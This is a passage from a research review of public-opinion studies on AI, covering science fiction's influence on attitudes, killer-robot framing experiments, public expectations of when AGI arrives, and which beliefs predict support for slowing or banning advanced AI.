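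Fiction also seems to give people a plot for the future. One student in the second wave imagined people fighting robots, then a robot dictatorship, then humans living in smaller civilisations. He said this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Vicsek and Pinter argue that such stories now circulate independently of the films they came from, which would help explain how "robots taking over" could become a widely shared way of thinking about AI. But most of the 60 students thought science fiction exaggerated a real problem. Two considered it highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic.

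There is also some evidence that fiction makes the risk seem unreal. Students typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, yet OpenAI's president was talking about an "AGI era" less than two years after the last interview. A few students had become more positive about AI because films seemed so one-sided. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, but this is an inference from how students talked. A direct test would describe the same danger in film language to some people and in plain language to others, and research on autonomous weapons comes close to that.

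### Killer robots and support for a ban

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using film images to scare the public. Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found in a 2013 survey that support for a campaign to ban them was about the same whichever name she used.

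In 2018 Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published an experiment on whether science fiction affects opposition to autonomous weapons, which they summarise on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, which should have brought science fiction to mind, and half afterwards. They also tested whether the label "killer robots" changed people's answers.

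Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the heaviest viewers were even more opposed when the film questions came first.

The overall result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment would reliably have detected a difference of about 9 percentage points in opposition. The result for heavy viewers is less reliable because there were fewer of them. If they made up a tenth of the sample, each half would have included only about 50, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 28 points. Statistically significant results from groups that small often exaggerate the true effect.

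When respondents could give reasons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, which also suggests that films matter little here. According to the Good Authority summary, respondents raised philosophical, moral and tactical objections. But people don't always know what has influenced them, as the seven Hungarian students showed.

Opposition to military AI is also narrower than a general fear of armed robots would predict. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. In every country, support was lowest for letting AI use lethal force entirely on its own. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of that use, but not of military AI in general. This looks more like a considered view about human control than a reaction to robots. But the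 survey didn't ask about films, so it can't show where that view came from.

A later experiment used film images directly and covered AI in general. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,936 US adults to see images of virtual assistants, friendly-looking personal robots or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* films), or no images at all. Separately, they randomised whether people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into an index of support from 0 to 4.

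The images had no significant effect on their own. With roughly 500 people per set, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely. But their effect depended on the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw virtual assistants with the hopeful text and lowest (2.22) among those who saw film villains with the warning.

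That half-point gap probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if neither text nor images mattered. Still, one would have expected these two groups to differ most, and the overall interaction between text and images was small but statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped people decide what the pictures implied about AI.

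Most Americans have known about the Terminator for years, so showing them a list of films or a picture only reminds them of what they already know. Both experiments could therefore miss a large effect that built up over decades. In the image experiment, even people who saw no pictures may have thought of films, because everyone read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves".

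Whole stories can have political effects that a still image may not. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, it didn't reduce their trust in politics. These outcomes are very different from support for a rule on AI, but they are a reason not to rule out fiction's influence on political attitudes.

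### Are science fiction fans more fearful?

Young and Carpenter's study doesn't show that watching science fiction made heavy viewers more opposed to autonomous weapons, although their answers fit the common idea that the genre makes its fans afraid of AI. People who already worry about machines may seek out films that dramatise the worry, or people who follow technology closely may both watch more science fiction and know more about autonomous weapons. The random order of the questions helps a little, because it couldn't affect who had become a fan. If fans were more opposed after the film questions, being reminded of the films probably affected their answers.

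Science fiction fans seem to be less fearful of AI in general than other people. The University of Delaware reports a 2020 survey in which 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. This is consistent with the result on weapons, since a fan can be enthusiastic about AI and still object to machines that kill without a human decision. But like that result, it is weak evidence that science fiction causes these attitudes, because people who like technology may choose to watch science fiction.

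Surveying the same people over time is a better test, because it shows whether viewers' attitudes go on to change. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with a US panel between March and October 2020 in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Following technology news predicted a change in support for AI. Science fiction viewing did so only in some combinations with other factors, such as following the news or talking about technology. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that films steadily make viewers more afraid. However, the study covered only seven months, and a film someone saw at age ten could have had its effect long before the first survey.

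### Distorted pictures and useful ones

Critics worry that killer-robot stories lead to bad decisions about AI. The writer Ed Finn, quoted in Good Authority, called such stories "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because they influence how people think AI systems should operate. The best argument for his view is that films tend to put the danger in a villain. An AI could cause a catastrophe without having a body or hating people, so someone who expects a Terminator might be wrongly reassured by polite software that stays inside a data centre.

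A resemblance to science fiction may also affect real decisions. After the New York police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, residents compared them to the machines that hunt people in an episode of *Black Mirror*. Nader and colleagues note that city council members made the same comparison when they denounced the decision. The contract ended in April 2021. It's unclear whether the comparison changed anyone's mind or just gave opponents a memorable way to make their case.

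But fiction can also help people think about how humans might lose control of AI, and some stories do this without a malevolent machine. One Hungarian student used *WALL-E* to describe a future in which machines do everything and people no longer feel useful. Some of the students also valued dystopian films for raising questions about control and dependence, whatever they thought of the plots.

People can also refer to a film in order to disagree with it. Only one person in the Texas focus groups considered doomsday scenarios like the one in *The Terminator* realistic, and that participant rejected the film's version. They thought a more likely danger was an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way", which would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Many AI safety researchers fear something much closer to this than to a robot uprising.

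So the evidence is against the simplest form of the distortion argument, that people come to believe in robot revolts by watching films about them. It is harder to dismiss the subtler argument that films limit the kinds of failure people can easily imagine and make the danger seem a century away. A student who expects an uprising in 2150 may take the risk seriously and still see no reason to pause AI development now.

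## AGI as a technology separate from today's AI

The students in Budapest typically placed the worst outcomes at least a century away. Americans expect advanced AI much sooner when pollsters ask them for a date, but their answers depend on what the pollsters call it. Some surveys give only a name, such as "AGI", while others define the technology in a sentence or describe it at length. Comparing these surveys gives indirect evidence of whether people think of AGI as separate from today's AI, but few researchers have asked directly.

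### Two years to AGI, five to human-level AI

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked US adults when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would be created. The questions ran from May to July 2023 in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a nationally representative survey that tracks how Americans see different kinds of AI. The median answer was 2 years for AGI and 5 years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, did not define the three terms because it wanted a baseline of what people took them to mean.

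The median respondent expected AGI three years before human-level AI, an order specialists would find strange. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the cognitive skills of a well-educated adult, so AGI and human-level AI should arrive at about the same time. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which if anything should take longer than matching them.

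The Sentience Institute takes the answers literally, as showing that Americans expect AI to become general first and to reach and pass human ability shortly afterwards. That view is coherent, and it resembles Agüera y Arcas's point that the first large language models were general but barely articulate. ChatGPT was less than a year old when people took the survey, and it could already write poems, explain tax rules and fix computer code. Someone who took "general" to mean "able to do many kinds of task" could reasonably have thought that AGI was close.

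But many respondents probably had no settled idea of what AGI meant. The phrases "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" indicate how capable the machine is, even to someone new to them. "Artificial general intelligence" doesn't, and "general" can suggest something ordinary. Some people may also have read "general" as "generative". Whichever explanation is right, the median respondent took AGI to be less capable than people, so those who support a rule on "AGI" in a survey that doesn't define it may have in mind something fairly close to ChatGPT.

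The three-year gap may also exaggerate how differently people understood the terms. People tend to estimate years in round figures such as 1, 2, 5 or 10. If 51 of 100 people say AGI will take 2 years or less, and the other 49 say 5 years or more, the median is 2. If three of the 51 change their answer to 5 when asked about human-level AI, the median rises to 5. The same rounding could hide a real difference between human-level AI and superintelligence, so the matching medians don't show that people expect both at once.

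Forecasters who work from precise definitions put these technologies in a different order. In December 2023, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected AGI in August 2032 and a weaker version of it in 2026. The Sentience Institute notes that Metaculus's wording makes human-level AI the easiest to achieve, followed by AGI and then superintelligence. Its question about human-level AI required only that a machine pass a conversation test with three human judges. So even well-informed people can put AGI before or after human-level AI, depending on the test used for each.

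### Describing the machine instead of naming it

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, tried to avoid this problem by describing advanced AI in detail in a survey of 2,000 US adults, which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals independently and "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". The examples included running a research project from start to finish, treating patients and carrying out a business plan over several years. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Neither description used the term "AGI", but expert-level AI would count as AGI on most definitions.

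In the institute's survey, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The median waiting times were therefore close to 2 and 5 years, almost exactly what AIMS had found for AGI and superintelligence more than two years earlier. If people had had particular dates in mind, the waits should have shrunk by about two years. Many respondents may mean "soon" when they choose two years and "a bit later" when they choose five. The match could also be a coincidence, because different people answered differently worded questions.

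Other polls suggest that the name and the question format can change expectations a great deal. In a 2023 UK poll by Public First, respondents on average expected human-level AGI to arrive between 2023 and 2029. In the US two years later, Public First (2025) found that just over 21% of people expected AGI before the end of the decade. That gap could reflect a difference between the countries, but more than twice that share of Americans told Bryson Gillette in the same year that expert-level AI would arrive within two years. Public opinion is unlikely to be that inconsistent about a single well-understood technology. Bryson Gillette's respondents may have found an early date more plausible because they had just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all working on expert-level AI.

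Respondents also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Bryson Gillette still concluded that few people expect such a rapid transition, though "few" seems to mean about a third. The firm grouped respondents by how well they knew what current AI can do, and apparently 42% of the high-knowledge group, 31% of the moderate group and 20% of the low group rated a rapid transition as very likely. The average, weighted by group size, is about 32%. By the same calculation, about 52% thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards, so many people evidently expect harm without expecting AI to improve itself rapidly.

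Sixty-four percent of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so at least 37% must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of anything that sounded careful.

The Future of Life Institute, which presents the survey as a "clear mandate" for caution, campaigns on this issue and led the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the survey's descriptions mentioned arguments on both sides, with respondents rating about as many benefits as risks. But the institute's headline that only 5% support fast, unregulated development counts only people who want advanced AI "as quickly as possible". Adding those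 who would leave it to normal business processes raises the share to 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI. The condition "until it is proven safe" also makes a pause easy to support, because it is awkward to argue for building something before anyone knows it is safe.

### Why one survey favours building AGI and another favours a ban

Earlier surveys that asked about AGI by name found more favorable views. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) compared two samples of nearly 500 US adults, from March 2021 and April 2023. It described AGI as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and measured agreement that AGI is possible to build, that people should build it, and that it should have the same rights as a human being. Respondents agreed most that AGI was possible and mostly disagreed that it should have human rights,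 and both views strengthened between 2021 and 2023. In both years they "weakly favored" building it, according to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024).

"Weakly favored" describes an average that many different sets of opinions could produce. If 45 of 100 people somewhat agree, 20 are neutral and 35 somewhat disagree, the average is slightly favourable even though most people haven't endorsed building AGI. Jones and Skiena planned to repeat the survey in spring 2024, but they don't appear to have published any results from it.

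In AIMS, by contrast, 63% supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans. The two surveys differ in at least four ways:

| | Jones and Skiena | AIMS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | March 2021 and April 2023 | May to July 2023 |
| Technology | AI able to do any intellectual task a human can | AGI that is "smarter than humans", with AGI undefined |
| Sample | Nearly 500 people per wave, from two online platforms | Nationally representative sample |
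| Question | Agreement that AGI should be built | Support for a ban |

The timing of the two surveys probably explains little of the difference between their results. Jones and Skiena ran their second wave about a month before AIMS began, and they found no significant change in support for building AGI over the previous two years, even though ChatGPT came out in between. Each wave had nearly 500 people, enough to reliably detect a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations. But Google closed its survey service in late 2022, so they had to recruit the 2023 sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. If Prolific users like technology more than other Americans do, the switch could have hidden a real fall in support.

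The same difference in samples could make Jones and Skiena's respondents more favourable than those in AIMS. Since April 2024, Jones has used Prolific to ask 11 Americans a day whether they support further development of AI. In *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, updated June 2026), only about 5% of the 8,551 respondents were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of US adults. Older respondents were slightly more supportive of AI, so a shortage of them wouldn't explain a favourable result. More importantly, Jones and Skiena got a similar answer in 2021 from a different platform, which makes an explanation based only on Prolific users less likely.

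The technology matters more, because an AI that can do what people do is less alarming than one that is smarter than they are. The Future of Life Institute survey gives a rough idea of how much more, since it asked the same people about both. In that survey, 57% said either that no one should ever develop expert-level AI or that development should wait until it was safe and controllable, and 64% said the same of superhuman AI. The share who chose "never" rose more, from 17% to 30%. These differences are real but too small to turn a public that favours building AGI into one where 63% want a ban. People can also be wary of AI that only matches humans. In a British poll by YouGov, 43% thought human-level AI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make it better.

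The question format could explain most of why surveys find both agreement that AGI should be built and support for banning it. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, would raise both. In AIMS, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the researchers asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to more than 100%, which is a sign of acquiescence.

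People can also agree with both statements sincerely. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 17% thought expert-level AI should never be developed, 40% thought it should wait until it was safe, 22% were ambivalent and 17% were in favour. If asked whether expert-level AI should be built, the 40% might agree because they want it eventually, and together with the 17% in favour they would make up 57%. The same 40% might also agree that the government should ban it, since nobody has shown that it is safe, and adding the 17% who never want it would again give 57%. These figures come from a different year and a different description, but they show that a single set of opinions can produce majorities for both building AGI and banning it.

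The date is the easiest difference between the two surveys to set aside, and the sample is probably a smaller part of the explanation. The description of the technology and the format of the question changed together, so we can't separate their effects by comparing the surveys. To separate them, a pollster would have to randomise both, asking some people about AI that equals humans and others about AI that surpasses them, and asking half of each group about building it and half about banning it.

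### A new kind of machine, or more of the same?

No published interview study or wording experiment appears to have tested whether non-experts see AGI as a new kind of machine or as a better version of the AI they already use, so the closest evidence is indirect.

If people saw AGI as very different from AI in general, they should support one more than the other. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed a representative sample of US adults in 2018 and found that 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and most of the others were neutral. The same survey defined "high-level machine intelligence", a specialist term that overlaps with AGI. Zhang and Dafoe describe support for developing it as similarly mixed in *High-level machine intelligence*. Jones and Skiena's "weakly favored" also resembles the result of Jones's weekly survey about developing AI in general, which ran from 2020 to 2022. In April 2022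 its average was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. This pattern would arise if people thought AGI was much like other AI, but also if they had no firm opinion of either and chose answers near the middle.

Attitudes to AI in general have since become less favourable. In Jones's daily survey, average support for further development of AI, on a scale from −3 to +3, fell from 0.99 in spring 2024 to 0.46 in May 2026. Support seems to have risen until about April 2025 and then declined. If people think of AGI as an extension of today's AI, support for building it has probably fallen too, but the daily survey doesn't mention AGI.

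Respondents' written reasons show why it is hard to separate AGI from today's AI. Jones asked only about "artificial intelligence", and 5,965 people explained their answers. One man wrote in April 2024 that further development was "how you get Skynet" and complained that no law banned building anything like it. A young woman supported AI because it helped with her work and was "like a personal friend". Both had read the same statement, but he was judging something like superintelligence and she was judging a chatbot. The odds of a respondent mentioning water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold per year. This suggests that people increasingly have present-day data centres in mind when they think about AI's future, though such answers were still a minority.

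People distinguish somewhat between levels of advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 18% of those who wanted to stop or delay superhuman AI were in favour of expert-level AI or ambivalent about it, a group that makes up about 12% of all adults. Most of the rest wanted to stop or delay expert-level AI too. Respondents rated the risks of the two almost equally. Between 59% and 64% considered each risk of expert-level AI a good reason not to develop it, compared with 61% to 66% for superhuman AI. The benefits seemed to differ more. While 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, only 58% said the same of using superhuman AI to end disease, ageing and death. Some people may therefore want stricter limits on superhuman AI because its benefits appeal to them less, rather than because they fear it more. This comparison is loose, because the lists of risks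 and benefits weren't identical.

The survey also suggests that familiarity with AI may affect which rules people want. Daily users most often chose to regulate advanced AI like software, while people who had never used AI most often chose slow, heavily regulated development, with an immediate pause second. Daily users may see advanced AI as a better version of a product they already use, which would give them a reason to prefer the rules that apply to such products. But Bryson Gillette didn't ask whether they saw it that way, and daily users may differ from everyone else in other ways, such as being more likely to work in technology.

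*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad viewpoints: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The two groups also differed in how important they considered AI safety. If the public divides in the same way, the important distinction may be between a tool and an agent rather than between today's AI and AGI. A person could already think of a chatbot as an agent, or expect AGI to be a tool.

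### Is AGI a real threshold?

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask the public about AGI, because the term is too vague to mean anything. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* criticizes news articles for defining AGI as AI that is better than humans at cognitive tasks without elaborating. The writer asks whether such AI must be better than some humans or all of them, and whether doing taxes, writing a poem or falling in love is a cognitive task. One friend told her that people would know AGI when they saw it. An AI engineer compared asking about AGI to asking when aliens will land.

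Critics also see the vagueness as commercially useful. A company that says it is close to AGI can attract investors and customers by presenting its current product as a step towards something historic. Without an agreed test, the company can also choose when to announce success, as OpenAI's president did with his "AGI era". On this view, a poll about AGI partly measures how people respond to a marketing term, and a law that applied only to "AGI" would give companies a reason to deny having built it.

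One reply is that a category can be real without a sharp boundary. Nobody can name the minute when a child becomes an adult, but the difference still matters. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the term "AGI" has been vague and have tried to make it measurable. They write in their abstract, quoted by the newsletter Daily Planet, that the lack of a concrete definition "obscures the gap" between today's specialised AI and human-level cognition. If they are right, dropping the term would make it harder to see how much of that gap is left.

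A stronger reply is that an AI that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of its successors, which would matter whatever anyone called it. Bryson Gillette described this possibility to respondents. But this argument supports a threshold at automated AI research, which an AI could reach while still being worse than most people at law or poetry. Critics can therefore accept the danger and still deny that "general" intelligence is the right threshold.

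Critics of the term "AGI" are right about its use in opinion research. The public expects AGI to arrive three years before human-level AI, so people aren't using the term as specialists do, and a pollster who leaves it undefined can't tell what they want to ban. But public concern about advanced AI doesn't necessarily come from the label. Bryson Gillette's poll described what the machines could do without using the term "AGI", and 64% of respondents still supported a pause.

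## Which beliefs predict support for slowing or banning advanced AI

Most Americans favour a pause on advanced AI when a pollster describes it to them, but a large minority don't. The most detailed evidence on what separates the two groups comes from the 2023 AIMS survey. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 US adults. People who saw more risk in AI were much more likely to support both slowing its development and banning its most advanced forms. Trust also predicted support, but less strongly, and the relationship was more complicated than the paper's abstract suggests.

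### How the survey measured risk, trust and support

Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that "robots/AIs" may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA, and future generations. None of the statements mentions AGI. Agreement was weakest for extinction (an average of 3.86, just below the neutral 4) and strongest for harm to future generations (5.07).

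Trust in AI is the average response to four statements about trusting chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. Trust in companies combines a direct question about trust with two others, on whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. Trust in government combines one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules. Someone can consider a government powerful without trusting it, so this index partly measures confidence that regulation could work.

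Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI by averaging respondents' agreement with public campaigns to slow development, agreement with government regulation that slows it, and disagreement with a statement opposing such regulation. They measured support for bans by averaging agreement with a ban on AGI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI, and a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs. People who scored high on one outcome tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.64), so the researchers estimated the models for the two outcomes together.

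### What predicted support

Each coefficient below estimates how support differs between people who differ on one trait but are alike on everything else in the model. All are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5% level. The race and ethnicity coefficients compare each group with Asian Americans.

| Predictor | Slowing, risk left out | Slowing, full model | Bans, risk left out | Bans, full model |
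| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49* | – | 0.59* |
| Trust in government | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.20* | 0.12* |
| Trust in companies | −0.27* | −0.14* | −0.11* | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37* | −0.18* | −0.39* | −0.16* |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.08* |
| Female | 0.07* | 0.06* | 0.11* | 0.11* |
| Income | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09* | 0.06 |
| Education | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
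| Conservative politics | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.10* | 0.04 |
| Exposure to AI | 0.04 | 0.16* | 0.09* | 0.01 |
| Black | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07* |
| Hispanic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Indigenous | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| White | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Other ethnicity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06* |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

The 0.16 for exposure to AI is probably a misprint. Trust in government has the same value and the same t-statistic (5.53), and in another version of the model the value for exposure to AI is −0.03.

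Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of both outcomes. Suppose two women, Ann and Beth, are alike in age, income, politics, trust and every other trait in the model, but Ann averages 3.75 on the four risk statements and Beth averages 5.37, one standard deviation higher. The model predicts that Beth's support for bans will be about 0.96 points higher on the seven-point scale (0.59 standard deviations). But the model leaves more than half of the variation in support unexplained, so if answers follow a bell curve, Beth would be the more supportive of the two in only about 7 out of 10 such pairs.

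Trust adds fairly little to predictions of support once perceived risk is known. On its own, perceived risk accounts for about 36% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 41% in support for bans (the squares of its correlations, 0.60 and 0.64). Adding all the trust measures and personal traits raises both figures only to 46%.

In the raw data, the index of trust in government is almost unrelated to support for slowing (−0.05) or banning (−0.01) advanced AI, although Bullock and colleagues write in their abstract that people with higher trust in government favour regulation. Answers to the one question directly about trusting governments correlate negatively with support for both (−0.28 and −0.20). The coefficients in the table are positive because they compare people who are similar to each other in how much they trust companies and AI, and among those people, the ones with more trust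 in government favour restrictions slightly more. The raw correlations are lower because people who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, and people who trust those tend to oppose restrictions.

When Bullock and colleagues replaced the index with the direct question, both coefficients in the full model fell to 0.08. Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from believing that governments are able to regulate AI, and may have less to do with trusting them. This fits research on climate policy, where beliefs about effectiveness also predicted support.

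### What the model leaves out

The survey measured how much risk people see in AI, but not what they picture when they think of it. Two people could both score 5.5 on perceived risk while picturing different things. One might picture a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and answer 1 on extinction and 7 on each of the three kinds of harm. The other might picture an AI that nobody can control, and answer 5 or 6 on everything. They are identical in the model, although they may want different laws. The model therefore tests whether perceived risk predicts policy support, but not whether people's pictures of AI affect how much risk they perceive.

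The ban index also combines support for bans that address different dangers. A ban on sentient AI might appeal to someone worried about machine suffering, while a ban on large data centres might appeal to someone worried about superintelligence. Many respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of stopping very advanced AI, since average support for the three bans was nearly the same (between 4.64 and 4.82). The data are public, so a researcher could check whether belief in extinction predicts support for some of these bans better than belief in other kinds of harm does.

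Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may partly explain why belief in AI risk correlates more strongly with support for bans (0.59) than with support for slowing AI (0.49). All seven statements about risk and bans are worded in the same direction, while the slowing index includes one worded the opposite way. But acquiescence can't explain most of the link between risk and bans. The statements about trusting AI are also worded for agreement, so acquiescence should make people who trust AI look more supportive of bans, yet the correlation between trust and support for bans is −0.38.

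### A German map of which answers depend on which

In June 2023, the polling company forsa telephoned 1,506 people in Germany for the federal government's press office. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a map in which an arrow from one question to another means that the odds of each answer to the second depend on the answer to the first. A program searched for the map that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey, and kept the arrows that came up often enough. The researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, such as those from opinions about AI to age or voting intention.

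Ninety percent of respondents said there should be legal requirements for AI. Their answers depended on how they intended to vote, whether they had recently seen anything about AI in the media, and what they thought of the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time:

| View of the EU's rules | Share of respondents | Want legal requirements for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
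| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

In Cremaschi and colleagues' data, people who found the EU's rules appropriate were about as likely to want legal requirements as people who found them too weak. Only the 11% who found the rules too strict were, unsurprisingly, less likely to want them. The paper concludes that support depends strongly on whether people consider the rules adequate, but the table shows only that this small group differs from the rest. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules, so many were probably forming an opinion on the spot.

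The paper also attributes 32.9% of the variance in support to people's opinion of the EU's rules, but this figure seems to be a share of the variation in the network's predictions. Judging by the published probabilities, that opinion accounts for only about 4.5% of the variation in whether people actually said yes.

Among people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% said the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Support for legal requirements differed much less in the network model. Following its arrows from fear to support gives predicted support of 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least.

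This result is compatible with the American one. When nine in ten people want legal requirements, fear can't raise support much further. AIMS asked about slowing and banning AI, which are much more demanding measures. The two studies suggest that fear affects how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want any.

The German survey also came closer than AIMS to recording what people picture. It asked everyone who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, to explain why in their own words. The answers fell into five themes: job losses, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and wider effects on society. Cremaschi and colleagues built a separate network for these respondents, in which the theme of a person's answer explained none of the variation in support for legal requirements (0.0% for every theme).

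That is evidence against the idea that people's pictures of AI determine whether they want it regulated at all, but we can learn little from it about which regulations they want. About 90% of this group wanted legal requirements, which leaves little variation to explain, and "legal requirements" covers everything from labels on fake videos to a ban on AGI.

Political leaning doesn't predict support consistently across countries. In Germany, 94% of left-leaning voters wanted legal requirements, compared with 88% of right-leaning ones. In the American data, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans, but not after controlling for perceived risk. In Britain, the research organisation NatCen finds that support for regulating AI is broadly similar across the political spectrum.

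### Six British groups and the rules they want

For *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults in November and December 2025. Stone used latent class analysis to group people with similar views about AI, including how concerned or excited they were, how fast they thought it was moving and who they expected to benefit. Stone did not estimate the effect of each belief. The survey also made people choose between two statements about AI in general. One called for strong laws to force companies to make AI safe, and the other for trusting companies to innovate responsibly without more rules.

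| Group | Share of adults | More concerned than excited | Trust government to control AI | AI is moving too fast | Want strong laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 3% | 89% | 96% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 10% | 75% | 94% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 10% | 74% | 90% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 38% | 57% | 74% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 17% | 51% | 73% |
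| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 41% | 28% | 69% |

The groups most concerned about AI also support strong laws the most. People's tendency to agree with any statement they are shown can't explain this, because they had to choose between two statements. The last column is the most informative, since Stone formed the groups using concern, trust and the perceived pace of AI, so the groups were bound to differ on those three measures.

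Majorities of all six groups want strong laws, so the groups differ mainly in how much control they want and how urgently they want it. Market Optimists are the only group in which a majority (54%) think the pace of AI is about right, and 24% would rather trust companies than have laws. Hopeful Regulators use AI just as much as Market Optimists, but are twice as likely to think it is moving too fast. In the Uncertain Middle, 17% couldn't choose between laws and trusting companies. Stone warns that Alarmed Populists could move from wanting to regulate AI to wanting to ban it if protection never arrives, but this is a forecast, not a survey result.

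The British groups that trust the government least are also the ones that most want strong laws, which matches the negative raw correlations in AIMS. Stone's explanation, based partly on five focus groups with 48 people, is that the public considers the government capable of regulating AI but too close to the industry. One participant, a policy researcher called Chioma, argued that people should demand a government capable of making the rules, because "the only entity that can make rules is government".

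Stone's survey also provides a rough test of whether people's pictures of AI predict the rules they want. Stone asked people to explain AI to a friend in their own words, then coded the metaphors in 2,758 answers. Market Optimists and Pragmatic Sceptics both described AI most often as a machine or tool (31% and 28%), but 69% of the Optimists and 94% of the Sceptics wanted strong laws. Alarmed Populists were the most likely to describe AI as something supernatural or from science fiction (18%, compared with 11% of the public), yet they wanted strong laws about as often as Pragmatic Sceptics did. This suggests that a group's picture of AI does not reliably predict its support for strong laws.

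The groups' pictures of AI overlap a great deal, which limits this comparison. Even among Alarmed Populists, more than four in five didn't use a supernatural or science fiction metaphor. A stronger test would compare individuals who used different metaphors but were equally concerned about AI. A metaphor also captures only part of a person's mental model, since two people who call AI a tool may disagree about whether anyone can switch it off.

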